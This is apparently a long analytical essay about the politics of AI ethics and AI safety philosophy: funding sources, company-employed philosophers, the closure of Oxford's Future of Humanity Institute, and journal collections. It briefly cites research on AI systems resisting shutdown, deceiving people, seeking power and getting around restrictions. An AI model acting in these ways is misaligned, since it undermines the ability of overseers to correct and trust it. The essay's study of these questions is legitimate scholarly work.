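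Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow a project to belong to more than one field, which answers the worry in principle. But if a company takes their advice and merges its ethics and safety teams, whoever runs the merged team may not assign anyone to questions about legitimacy. Albergotti reports that Google has already moved 90% of its Responsible Innovation Team, an ethics group, into its trust and safety team.

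Not all ethicists want the wide definition. Fearnley and Habli quote John Tasioulas, director of Oxford's institute for AI ethics, who complained that the British summit's declaration stretched safety to include human rights as well as catastrophe and threats of death or injury. On this point he is closer to Yudkowsky than to Lazar and Nelson.

Wang sees some advantage in leaving the term "AI safety" loose, and treats it as a boundary object, which different groups can use together without agreeing on exactly what it means. The Biden administration's executive order, for instance, put civil rights, job disruption and biosecurity under one heading. A loose term also lets people challenge each other's use of it. At the British summit, Harris asked whether explicit deepfakes made by an abusive partner were not "existential" for the woman depicted.

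### Priorities within a wider field

A loose term can help people sign a joint statement, but it will not help them divide a budget, and neither will the Safety Conception. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to compare projects by how much harm they prevent. They accept that work on catastrophe should come first if it prevents the most harm, but they suspect that it does not. A safety philosopher could adopt their definition, judge catastrophe to be likely, and spend nearly all the money on preventing it.

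The definition would still change how people have to argue. At present, a panel of catastrophe specialists can reject an application for a bias audit as outside its remit. Under the Safety Conception, the panel would have to compare the audit with, for example, a test for deception, and justify its choice. A panel member who knows about discrimination could dispute that justification, but without such a member, bias audits may lose every year even though they officially count as safety research.

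Even a mixed panel would have to decide how likely a catastrophe is. Thorstad's and Soares's estimates of the risk differ by a factor of nearly four million, and the two could agree completely on what AI safety means without bringing those estimates any closer.

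## Funding from philanthropists, donors and AI companies

Technology companies, public research councils, rich individuals and foundations linked to effective altruism have funded philosophical work on AI. Digital ethicists accuse the foundations of paying for attention to the risk of extinction. Critics of company money, many of them also ethicists, say it pays for ethics too mild to trouble the companies.

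Either accusation can mean several things. A donor might influence which topics philosophers study, by funding work on AI agents but not on welfare software. It might favor philosophers who already hold views it likes. Or its money might change a philosopher's conclusions, so that she judges a product acceptable when she would otherwise have called it unfair. This last charge is the most serious and the hardest to prove, because nobody can know what she would have written without the grant.

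### The Center for AI Safety's philosophy fellowship

The Center for AI Safety ran a philosophy fellowship in 2023. It offered PhD students and postdoctoral researchers in philosophy a $60,000 grant, their student fees and help with housing to work on conceptual problems in AI safety from January to August (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022, *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety*). The programme also supported professors, according to *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*, a collection of the fellows' drafts. One of these professors was Cameron Kirk-Giannini, then an assistant professor at Rutgers. He worked on AI wellbeing and on how future AI systems might cooperate or come into conflict, according to the Center's short profile, *Cameron Kirk-Giannini*.

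According to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023), the money came from a $1,433,000 grant made in February 2023, a month after the fellowship was due to start. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), a large grantmaker with roots in effective altruism, recommended the grant. It also paid for a workshop on adversarial robustness (making models withstand deliberate attempts to fool them) and for prizes in safety competitions at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Individual grants for ten fellows would alone have cost $600,000, so the philosophers probably received a large share of the total.

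The Center for AI Safety, in *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*, credited the fellows with eighteen original papers. Even if the whole grant had gone to these papers, each would have cost just under $80,000. The center's news list names thirteen papers: nine drafts and four journal articles. Some fit the donor's interests. Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* is about the difficulty of designing a useful agent that still lets people turn it off, and Simon Goldstein's *Shutdown-Seeking AI* discusses giving a system the goal of being shut down.

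Other papers on the list weakened the case for catastrophe:

- Thornley's *There Are No Coherence Theorems* attacked a common argument in AI safety. Some researchers had claimed that, according to certain theorems, an agent must maximise expected utility or else fall into choices that leave it worse off for certain. Thornley argued that no theorem shows this.
- Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* used decision theory to test Bostrom's claim about shared intermediate goals. He found that an agent with randomly chosen desires would lean towards preserving those desires and keeping its options open. He did not find the other tendencies on Bostrom's list, and thought the result gave Bostrom's conclusion weak support at best.
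- Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* argued that agents built around language models are safer than many alternatives, partly because they keep their plans in ordinary language that people can read.

All of these philosophers spent months on the donor's question, and people who thought the subject silly were unlikely to apply. The fellowship is therefore good evidence that funding influences which topics philosophers work on, and some evidence that it influences who works on them. There is no sign that the money determined their conclusions, since the fellowship produced little agreement.

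Nine of the program's guest speakers were philosophers or ethicists and four were computer scientists. They included Vincent Müller, who had challenged the orthogonality argument the year before, and Wendell Wallach, a Yale scholar who had worked on machine ethics since long before ChatGPT. The organisers were evidently willing to hear from critics, though most of the philosophers they invited were known for work in general ethics or decision theory, not the study of computing.

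Among the former fellows, Robert Long now runs Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could have wellbeing or moral status, according to Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026). Goldstein moved to the University of Hong Kong and co-wrote *AI Survival Stories*. Kirk-Giannini stayed at Rutgers. In 2025 he and another fellow, Jacqueline Harding of Stanford, published *What Is AI Safety?*, which urged safety funders to look beyond catastrophic risks. During the fellowship, the two had written a newspaper article, "AI's Future Worries Us. So Does Its Present". Daily Nous was unsure in March 2026 whether the center still employed any philosophers.

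### Who has paid for what

The grant that included the fellowship made up 11% of the center's four grants from Open Philanthropy, which total about $12.5 million. Good Ventures lists a separate grant of $5,160,000 for the center's general work, and Open Philanthropy followed it with another of $4,025,729 in 2023. In October of that year, Open Philanthropy also made an "exit grant", which *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* describes as roughly a year's operating money.

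Digital ethics has received bigger single gifts. In June 2019 Stephen Schwarzman, head of the investment firm Blackstone, gave Oxford £150 million for a new humanities centre that would also house an Institute for Ethics in AI. In January 2019 Facebook promised $7.5 million over five years for an institute of AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich.

| Donor | Purpose | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
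| Facebook | AI ethics institute, Munich | $7.5 million | 2019 |
| Stephen Schwarzman | Oxford humanities centre, including its AI ethics institute | £150 million | 2019 |
| Amazon and the US National Science Foundation | Research on fairness in AI | $20 million | 2019 |
| Arts and Humanities Research Council (UK) | Programme on responsible AI | £8.5 million | 2022 |
| Open Philanthropy | University course on the philosophy of AI | $15,524 | 2022 |
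| Open Philanthropy | Center for AI Safety, general support | $5.16 million | 2022 |
| Open Philanthropy | Philosophy fellowship, workshop and prizes | $1.43 million | 2023 |
| Open Philanthropy | Center for AI Safety, further general support | $4.03 million | 2023 |
| Open Philanthropy | Center for AI Safety, exit grant | $1.87 million | 2023 |

The rows are hard to compare because most of Schwarzman's gift was for a building and for the humanities in general, and most of the money for the Center for AI Safety was spent on things other than philosophy. Still, the table does not fit the common view that safety philosophers are well funded and ethicists are poorly funded. That view is more accurate for AI safety as a whole. According to Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site, Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants totaled more than $336 million by June 2025. If that figure is right, the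 fellowship grant was about 0.4% of the total.

The ethicists can also get public money, which few people on either side object to. Shannon Vallor co-directs the British programme in the table, and research councils usually have other academics judge the applications. But some public programmes also take company money. Amazon paid for part of the American fairness programme, so an applicant who wanted to study bias in Amazon's own products might have wondered how the proposal would be received.

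Safety philosophy has depended on fewer donors. One of the largest, the FTX Future Fund, was the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. It began giving to effective altruist and longtermist causes in 2022 and dissolved that November when the exchange went bankrupt. Grantees lost money they had been counting on, and the field became more dependent on Open Philanthropy. Researchers at nonprofits are more vulnerable to the loss of a donor than academics with permanent posts, because they may have to find another job.

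Some newer donors fit neither group. The Cosmos Institute, which the entrepreneur Brendan McCord founded in 2024, supports a laboratory for human-centred AI at Oxford and gives grants to people who build software based on philosophical ideas. It focuses mainly on human autonomy and the search for truth. Its worry that people will hand their judgement over to machines is closer to Vallor's than to Bostrom's, but its money comes from the technology sector.

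The smallest grant in the table is the clearest example of a donor choosing a topic. Open Philanthropy (2022) gave the University of Washington $15,524 so that Jared Moore could develop a course on the philosophy of AI. It had invited applications for courses on subjects relevant to its grantmaking. As far as the grant's terms show, nobody told Moore what to teach about those subjects, but a lecturer who wanted to design a course on Kant would have needed another funder.

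### How philanthropy built an audience for existential risk

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) make the academic version of the charge against philanthropy in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. Their paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who gets her reading, her career advice and her idea of what is important from this community. She joins a student society, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the debates on online forums and decides to devote her career to the risks of AI. She then takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the same forums in her spare time.

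Ahmed and colleagues examined four kinds of activity: forums and career advice, forecasting AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They contend that these reinforce one another. For example, a forecast that dangerous AI is near gives students a reason to change careers, and some of those students go on to write the research that later forecasters cite. Donors paid for much of the growth. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the Future Fund's 2022 grants went to organisations, research and media projects that widened the community's influence on how outsiders think about AI, and within a year existential risk was regularly in the news.

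The Center for AI Safety fits this account. One grant paid for both philosophers and competition prizes, and the center had articulate academics available when it released its statement on extinction on 30 May 2023. Goldstein appeared on the Australian channel SBS the next day. Nathaniel Sharadin, another fellow, appeared on BBC radio the day after that and on Bloomberg's London station five days later.

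However, donors' money did not create public interest in extinction by itself. FTX, one of the field's largest donors, went bankrupt in the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, and public interest rose sharply only the following spring. The dates suggest that the money mattered because it had paid for organisations and spokespeople who were ready to answer when ChatGPT led journalists to ask about the dangers of AI.

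The study also describes only one community, and Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left the ethicists out. Fairness researchers have their own conferences, mentors, shared values and donors, so a similar study might find that they too recruit students and pass on a view of what matters. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of the culture the study describes comes from effective altruist money and how much is typical of young fields. The study does give good reason to think that the money helped determine which questions were asked and who was there to ask them. Whether the answers are true has to be judged from the arguments.

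A large gift does not guarantee a place in a university either. Bostrom's institute had rich supporters, and Oxford still froze its fundraising.

### Company money and the "Grey Hoodie Project"

Critics usually accuse companies of ethics washing, which means using ethicists or ethical language to improve a company's image without changing what it does. For example, a company might announce an ethics council, quote its members in a brochure, and then launch a product they advised against.

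In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compare technology companies with twentieth-century tobacco companies. The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit sympathetic scientists. In 1954, when smokers were starting to hear about the risk of lung cancer, the tobacco companies promised in hundreds of newspapers to cooperate with public health researchers, and set up a body to fund them. By 1986 it had spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. A lot of this research was good. But lawyers often chose the projects, and they turned down any proposal that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. They preferred to pay for basic research on cancer, or for studies of other possible causes, such as keeping pet birds.

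This history shows that a donor can mislead the public without corrupting any scientists. If every paper on pet birds is honest but nobody can get a grant to study cigarettes, readers of the journals will still get the wrong idea about what causes lung cancer. The equivalent in AI would be a company that generously funds work on mathematical definitions of fairness but never funds research on whether it should sell facial recognition to the police.

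Abdalla and Abdalla looked for financial ties among computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto, mainly in the professors' published CVs and websites. They counted fourteen companies as "Big Tech", including Google, Facebook, Amazon and OpenAI. The table shows how many professors had ever won a grant or award from one of them.

| Professors | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Funded, as a share of known cases |
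|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer scientists | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |
| Those working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| Those with at least one paper on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |

The paper's two best-known figures became the 58% for AI ethics and a higher figure of 97%. The 97% also counts PhD funding and any past job at a company, including internships and consultancy. By that measure, 32 of the 33 professors whose ties Abdalla and Abdalla could establish had received money.

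Both percentages leave out the sixteen professors whose ties were unknown, but company money was common whatever those ties were. The 58% would fall to 39% if none of the sixteen had received a grant and rise to 71% if all had. On the same assumptions, the wider measure would range from 65% to 98%.

But the table gives little reason to think that companies sought out ethicists. The share with company grants is the same for everyone who works on AI, and an ethicist in a computer science department is usually also an AI researcher who might have won the grant for other work. Abdalla and Abdalla recognise this problem, which is why they report AI researchers separately. They did not read the professors' papers to see whether those with grants wrote more favourably about the companies. They also say they cannot prove that the companies intended to influence academics, because evidence of the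 tobacco companies' motives came to light only when courts forced them to hand over their documents.

The paper itself shows the limits of the 97% figure. Mohamed Abdalla once interned at Google and received funding from Toronto's Vector Institute, which gets about a third of its money from industry. He has a financial tie to Big Tech by his own broad measure, yet he still compared Google to cigarette makers.

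Google also sponsored the first three FAccT conferences, where ethicists met, and Microsoft and Facebook each sponsored two of them. Abdalla and Abdalla found seventeen commentaries in *Nature* and *Science* by academics or industry researchers on the social effects of AI, and ten had at least one author with past or present financial ties to the companies. They argue that such sponsors can steer a discussion without forbidding anything. At a Google workshop, for instance, speakers treated privacy mostly as a technical matter of keeping data from attackers, and less as a human right.

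Their evidence on ethics washing concerns the Partnership on AI, which Google, Facebook, Amazon and other companies founded in 2016 to develop good practice with universities and campaigners. Access Now, a human rights organisation, later resigned because it had not found that the partnership changed its member companies' attitudes. One academic participant concluded that the nonprofits mainly served to make the project look legitimate.

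None of the figures is about philosophers. Philosophers need less money than computer scientists, since they rarely have to buy computing power, and many do without outside grants. Abdalla and Abdalla suggest keeping research on AI ethics separate from computer science departments, so that companies could keep funding technical work without affecting the ethics. Moving the ethics research to a philosophy department would only partly achieve this, because a company can also give money to ethicists directly, as happened at the Munich institute.

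### Evidence that money changes conclusions

The best evidence that gifts can change what experts do comes from medicine. Ciurria (2025), a philosopher writing on academic freedom, cites research on drug companies' payments to hundreds of thousands of American doctors. Even a meal worth less than $20 affected how often doctors prescribed the company's drug, and those who were sure that such a meal could not influence them were, if anything, easier to influence. Ciurria asks whether donations could likewise bias philosophers towards free-market views.

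The question is fair, but the comparison with doctors has limits. Researchers can count a doctor's prescriptions before and after a sponsored lunch, whereas philosophers publish a few articles a year on changing subjects, and there is no agreed way to score them. Philosophers are also supposed to publish the reasons for their conclusions so that other people can challenge them. This gives some protection against bad arguments, but it doesn't help when an argument is never made because nobody had the funding.

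The example in the *Grey Hoodie Project* closest to philosophy is hard to interpret for another reason. Abdalla and Abdalla refer to press reports of academics who received industry funding after expressing views that suited the industry. For those views, they cite a 2017 article by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, which argued that European data protection law contains no right to an explanation of automated decisions. If the funding came after the article, it cannot have produced the article's conclusion. Later papers defending the same view would also be little evidence of influence, since people tend to go on defending views they already hold. At most, the example would show that companies chose to fund people who already agreed with them.

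There is more direct evidence that donors choose carefully whom to fund. Abdalla and Abdalla cite The Intercept's report that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, took advice on which academic AI ethicists his private foundation should fund. Taking expert advice is a normal way for a foundation to choose, but outsiders cannot tell whether a donor has passed over a critic because her work was weak or because it was unwelcome.

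With enough data, a researcher could tell whether a company funds philosophers who are already lenient or whether its funding makes them lenient. Suppose 40 philosophers write about one company's hiring software, and 20 of them have grants from the company. Of the grant holders, 5 call the software unfair, compared with 12 of the others. The company may have softened 7 verdicts, or it may have avoided funding likely critics. The researcher could check what the grant holders wrote about similar products before they received the money. If only 5 were critical then, the company chose lenient people, but if 12 were, it is much more likely that the grants influenced them.

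Neither the study of safety's epistemic culture nor the *Grey Hoodie Project* made a comparison like this. Both, along with the grant records, support the claim that donors on both sides influence which topics philosophers work on and, less certainly, which philosophers get the chance to do so. There is strong evidence that funding changes doctors' conclusions, but hardly any that it changes those of philosophers.

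### Philosophers on company payrolls

Philosophers employed by AI companies depend more on their funder than grant holders do, since a grant holder can at least take the next article elsewhere. An employee's salary, colleagues and access to the models all come from the company she may need to criticise. More philosophers were in this position in 2026 than before. In March, Daily Nous named four at Anthropic (Amanda Askell, Joseph Carlsmith, Ben Levinstein and Jackson Kernion) and five at Google DeepMind (Iason Gabriel, Adam Bales, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Arianna Manzini and Julia Haas), and thought that DeepMind probably had others. In July it added Harvey Lederman, who was joining Anthropic while on leave from the University of Texas and planned to keep teaching at New York University. Observer's *The Philosophers Shaping Today’s Most Powerful A.I. at Top Firms* (2026) reports that DeepMind also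 hired Henry Shevlin of Cambridge to work on machine consciousness and people's relationships with AI.

AI companies have hired both digital ethicists and safety philosophers, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh belong to both groups. Carlsmith, whose report built on a chain of probabilities is a standard text of safety philosophy, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy before moving to Anthropic in 2025. His career has thus depended on both sources of funding that critics distrust. This is a reason to read his premises carefully, but it doesn't show that they are false.

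Some of the work directly affects the products. Askell led the writing of the latest constitution for Anthropic's Claude models, a 78-page statement of principles that the company published in January 2026. According to *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers*, an article from *The Economist* reprinted by Hindustan Times, Claude's constitutions have drawn on sources including Kant, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Gabriel told the reporter that efforts to give models a Socratic awareness of their own ignorance had helped reduce made-up answers across the industry. He may be right, but developers made many other changes in the same years, and he has an obvious interest in showing that philosophers are valuable.

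Commentators disagree about whether AI companies' hiring of philosophers is ethics washing. Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, told Observer that the companies were hiring good people who "probe the issues", and not just "PR types". His judgement is informed, but he is not neutral, since Shevlin was once his PhD student. A reader of the Daily Nous list feared that the companies were hiring philosophers to make the public more comfortable with their products.

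Both could be right. A company can hire an excellent philosopher, take her advice about how a chatbot should talk to a grieving user, and enjoy the good publicity. Whether this is ethics washing depends on what happens when her advice would cost the company money. If she thinks it should delay a profitable model, it matters whether the managers have to answer her and whether she can say publicly that they did not. Outsiders can learn little about this from the quality of the people hired.

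In 2026, Anthropic refused to let the American government use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Oisín Keohane, a philosopher at Dundee, cited the refusal in an interview as a sign that the question of whether philosophy can make AI ethical is no longer merely academic. He also warned that "anyone selling philosophy as a guarantee is overselling it" (University of Dundee, *From Dundee to Claude’s constitution*, 2026). The refusal shows that a company will sometimes turn down a powerful customer on ethical grounds, but it would take evidence from inside Anthropic to know whether a philosopher's argument influenced the decision.

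The number of jobs is also easy to exaggerate. Floridi, now at Yale, told *The Economist* that philosophy departments were suffering a "haemorrhaging" of staff. In *The Philosophy Job Market Deepfake*, a guest post on Daily Nous, Kagan disputes the claim that AI has opened a new career path for philosophers, and the figures that journalists quote give that claim little support. In 2024, 5.1% of American philosophy graduates were unemployed, against 7% of computer science graduates. But these figures cover graduates in every kind of job, and very few of them can have been working for Anthropic. Philosophy and religion graduates earn a median of $65,000, which Observer notes is $5,000 below the figure for all graduates.

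The comments on the Daily Nous list give a better idea of the work available outside the top positions. One reader, about to finish a PhD in AI ethics and governance, found that most openings at AI companies required programming experience he did not have. The philosopher Samuel Elgin does occasional consulting but has no say in what the company builds. He gives a model a moral dilemma, challenges the weak points in its argument, and writes a report on how well it reasoned.

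The best argument for accepting a senior post at an AI company is access. A philosopher at a university usually sees a model when the public does, after the company has settled most of its behaviour. A philosopher at the company can test it months earlier, ask the engineers why it behaves as it does, and perhaps get it changed. Abdalla and Abdalla concede much of this argument. They write that critical research is nearly impossible unless the companies open up systems they protect as trade secrets, so academics who want to do good have to accept a conflict of interest.

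An AI company that employs philosophers can control what they say. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult its policy and public relations teams before writing on certain sensitive topics. The documents date from 2020 and concern scientists, so they do not show how DeepMind or Anthropic treats philosophers now. But they are evidence that a company tried to change what its researchers wrote, and no one has found similar evidence about the grants to universities.

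Abdalla and Abdalla would prefer a law requiring companies to give independent academics access to their systems. A philosopher could then study an unreleased model without working for the company that made it, and publish the results without its lawyers' approval.

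## Who counts as an authority in philosophy departments and journals

A philosopher who works at an AI company may know things about its models that nobody outside the company can check. Other philosophers base their authority on years of work in technology ethics, skill with arguments, technical training or fame. Departments and journals have to decide how much weight to give each of these, and both digital ethicists and AI safety philosophers tend to value the qualifications they already have.

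### Five kinds of expertise

Digital ethicists usually point to their record as evidence of their authority. When the *American Philosophical Quarterly*, a general philosophy journal, planned three issues on the ethics of AI, it invited Luciano Floridi to edit them. The University of Illinois Press, which publishes the journal, credits him with more than 300 papers. Someone who has worked on privacy for thirty years knows which remedies people have tried and how companies got around them. She might see at once that a consent form for chatbot users repeats the mistakes of cookie notices, which most people dismiss without reading. A long record is less useful for predicting what engineers will build next. For example, Floridi already had a long record in 2016, when he used a chatbot's blunder to show how little such programs could do.

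Safety philosophers more often offer analytic skill, which they can bring from other subjects and which the Center for AI Safety wanted from its fellows. Elliott Thornley did not need experiments to argue that certain theorems do not prove what some safety researchers thought they proved, and any reader with the right training can check his reasoning. But a valid argument can start from a false premise about how AI systems behave, and checking the logic will not reveal that mistake. Many digital ethicists have the same analytic training, so it does little to distinguish the two groups.

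Dan Hendrycks, who co-edited a collection on AI safety for the journal *Philosophical Studies*, is qualified mainly by his technical knowledge. He has a doctorate in machine learning and, according to the Center for AI Safety, which he founded, has trained language models to answer ethical questions. A person with this background can tell whether a proposed safeguard would work on a real model. Some questions need both technical and philosophical training. Benjamin Levinstein's paper in the collection, "Still No Lie Detector for Language Models", discusses empirical and conceptual obstacles to telling whether a model is lying. An engineer might report that a detector is right nine times out of ten, and a philosopher would ask whether the model has beliefs it could lie about. Neither the detector's accuracy nor an answer about the model's beliefs would be enough to settle whether a company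 may sell the model to schools.

Philosophers from both groups work at AI companies and can claim inside access, but their readers often cannot verify what they report.

Nick Bostrom has had the widest public reputation among AI safety philosophers. The journalist Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised *Superintelligence* and that Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee in October 2015. Gates's praise shows that an influential reader found the book worth discussing, but it isn't evidence for the orthogonality thesis. Digital ethicists have also advised officials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many philosophers helped governments and international bodies draw up ethical principles for AI between about 2015 and 2020. Lawyers and technical experts then took over drafting the actual rules, and philosophical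 work got much less attention.

The same entry says the ethics of AI requires normative ethics, metaethics, an understanding of the technology, and expertise in each area of life that AI affects. Hardly anyone has all of these. It also says the field probably still lacks a settled scope, method or canon, so a hiring committee cannot simply ask whether a candidate knows the classics.

It is more useful to judge experts by the question they are supposed to decide. If a university wants an AI agent to run a chemistry laboratory overnight, an engineer can say whether the agent could get around its restrictions. A decision theorist can say whether the agent's goals would give it a reason to do so. A technology ethicist can say who should be held responsible for an accident, and what happened when hospitals or factories automated their night shifts. An expert on one of these questions may be no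 better than a layperson on the other two.

### Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy but judged people and ideas by its own standards. It started in 2005 with three years of funding from the IT entrepreneur James Martin. The fullest insider account is its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), written by one of its first researchers. Sandberg recalls that the small early team felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise, and that outside faculty members sat on its appointment panels. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and chapters.

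The institute also shared offices with the respected Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, and the two worked together on the ethics of human enhancement. In 2008, Rebecca Roache defended speculative ethics against Nordmann and took part in one of the institute's workshops on global catastrophic risk.

AI became a main subject at the Future of Humanity Institute from about 2011, when the institute began hiring technical safety researchers. Many AI practitioners doubted that there was real science in AI safety, so members started publishing at AI conferences to gain recognition from computer scientists. This did little for their standing among philosophers. Funding also grew after the success of *Superintelligence*. Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) announced a gift of up to £13.3 million from Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, the largest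 in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy.

At its peak, just before the pandemic, the institute had about 40 staff. According to Ough, many more came from outside philosophy than from within it. They did not have to teach and felt less and less pressure to publish in journals. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told him that the faculty valued "peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals that get cited a lot", while the institute valued ideas that could improve the world.

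In 2020 the faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring. Much of the £13.3 million remained unspent, partly because the faculty had too few administrators to handle the appointments. The AI governance team, by then the institute's largest, left the university in 2021 and became an independent organisation. By June 2022 the institute's staff had shrunk to its 2017 size.

In January 2023 a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public, and he apologised for it. Oxford suspended him during an investigation, then told him in August that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. Late that year the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

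### Explanations of the closure

The Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in its closing statement. Sandberg's report more bluntly describes a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". After the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into the institute's account. Ough adds the case of Jan Kulveit, who had led a forecasting project during the first wave of Covid-19 and wanted to extend it to the whole world. A philanthropic funder offered to pay, but part of the money would have gone to outside software engineers, and the university found it too difficult to accept, so the expansion never happened.

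In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg also admits that the institute put too little effort into university politics to form a stable relationship with the faculty, several times misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages, and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, had made a similar criticism in his resignation letter in August 2021. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research before relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom thinks it set the institute back by about a year.

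Other former staff told Ough about smaller irritations. The university criticized people for using Gmail and for travelling without risk assessments. The institute once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty had to pay the monthly bill. Such incidents are too minor to close a research institute, but an administrator who deals with them every week may start answering its requests more slowly.

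Bostrom's own explanation is cultural. He told Ough that the faculty was used to hiring someone to teach ancient philosophy and, forty years later, hiring a replacement to teach the same subject, while he needed to move people quickly to whatever subject seemed most important. His description is a caricature, but the difference is real, since a faculty has to cover its lectures every year and the institute had none. He now wishes he had closed the institute himself in 2019 or 2020.

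Oxford gave no detailed public reason. It told Ough that it regularly considers how best to structure its research and had then decided to close the institute. It told the student newspaper that the decision had been difficult, and thanked the researchers for an important contribution. Bostrom says the university told him privately that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute. Staff also complained that administrators were overstretched, but suspected that the obstruction was deliberate.

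Scandal was probably not the original cause of the institute's closure, because the freeze began in 2020, two years before Sam Bankman-Fried's companies collapsed and more than two before the email came out. The scandals may have made the faculty less willing to keep the institute going in 2023. According to Bostrom, the university denied that the email had anything to do with its decision, and Ough writes that Oxford has not contradicted this account. Readers of Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* could easily have concluded that scandal was the cause, since the article described the email and Bankman-Fried's fraud and took its headline from Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism.

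The evidence points to a conflict over both administration and academic norms, which were hard to separate. Sandberg reports that the institute found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose home discipline was not philosophy. An administrator could defend this as an ordinary rule for philosophy faculty posts, but it also implies a judgment about whose knowledge counts, and it made it very hard to build a team of engineers, biologists and economists. Sandberg adds that the preference for postdocs from elite universities sometimes kept the institute from hiring people from under-represented groups.

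The Global Priorities Institute, another Oxford research group working on longtermism, outlasted Bostrom's institute. If the faculty had objected mainly to the subject, it would presumably have objected to both. Ough considers the Global Priorities Institute less eccentric and easier for other academics to understand. The two institutes also differed in size and management, so the comparison cannot prove much, but it suggests that a philosophy faculty could tolerate large questions about the future when people asked them in ordinary journal articles.

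Digital ethicists hardly appear in this history. Floridi worked for many years at the Oxford Internet Institute, which belongs to the university's social sciences. The Institute for Ethics in AI, which Stephen Schwarzman's gift helped to create, is closer to the dispute because it is attached to the Faculty of Philosophy. It was getting started at about the time the faculty stopped Bostrom's institute from hiring. The episode is poor evidence that the faculty chose one kind of AI ethics over the other, or that digital ethicists pushed safety philosophers out of Oxford. Neither Sandberg nor Ough describes anyone from the new institute as taking part in the dispute, and faculties often open one centre while closing another.

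### Two journal collections

Journals can be compared more directly, because two general philosophy journals invited papers on AI within months of the 2023 open letters. University of Illinois Press' *Call for Papers* gave a 31 July deadline for Floridi's collection on the ethics of AI. It also announced a separate issue, edited by Selmer Bringsjord, on whether AI systems can be genuine moral agents. On 20 June, the Center for AI Safety advertised the *Philosophical Studies* collection on AI safety, edited by Hendrycks and Cameron Kirk-Giannini, with a 1 November deadline.

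The catalogue of the KB, the national library of the Netherlands, lists the contents of the safety collection. The table compares nine papers from the collection with the first of Floridi's three issues.

| | *American Philosophical Quarterly* | *Philosophical Studies* |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The ethics of AI | AI safety |
| Guest editors | Luciano Floridi | Cameron Kirk-Giannini and Dan Hendrycks |
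| Published | October 2024 (first issue) | 2025, with some papers online in 2024 |
| Topics | The capability approach, medicine, algorithmic fairness, emotional AI | Shutdown, deception, power-seeking, teaching AI moral rules, existential risk |
| Authors (lead authors only for *Philosophical Studies*) | Blatter, Diaz, Graves, Hanui, Harris, Hummel, Ratti, Shuttleworth, Webb | Bales, Boudry, D'Alessandro, Goldstein, Harding, Kasirzadeh, Levinstein, Sharadin, Thornley |

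No name appears in both lists. The topics hardly overlap either, although some are close in substance. For example, D’Alessandro’s *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (2024) examines the hope that an AI system with the right ethical rules would be unlikely to harm people. Deontology, the view that some acts are wrong however much good they would do, looks attractive because many people accept it and engineers may find rules easier to build in than calculations of overall welfare. Machine ethicists had been asking how to put moral rules into computers since the early 2000s.

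Floridi's choice of topics is clearest from his introduction. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Floridi (2024) sorts the problems into old ones that AI has made worse or changed, and new ones. The old problems are bias, privacy, unclear responsibility, lost jobs and pollution from data centres. The new ones concern copyright, the large volume of machine-made content, and what he calls hypersuasion, AI's power to steer people's choices by tailoring what they see. To show why the origin of a text matters, he argues that even if a reader can't tell a page of Anne Frank's diary from an imitation by ChatGPT, it makes a profound difference which of them wrote it.

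He is interested in dangerous systems and discusses autonomous weapons and AI-assisted hacking, but he does not mention alignment or existential risk. He is more concerned with who is responsible when a weapon kills the wrong people than with whether an AI system might turn against its makers.

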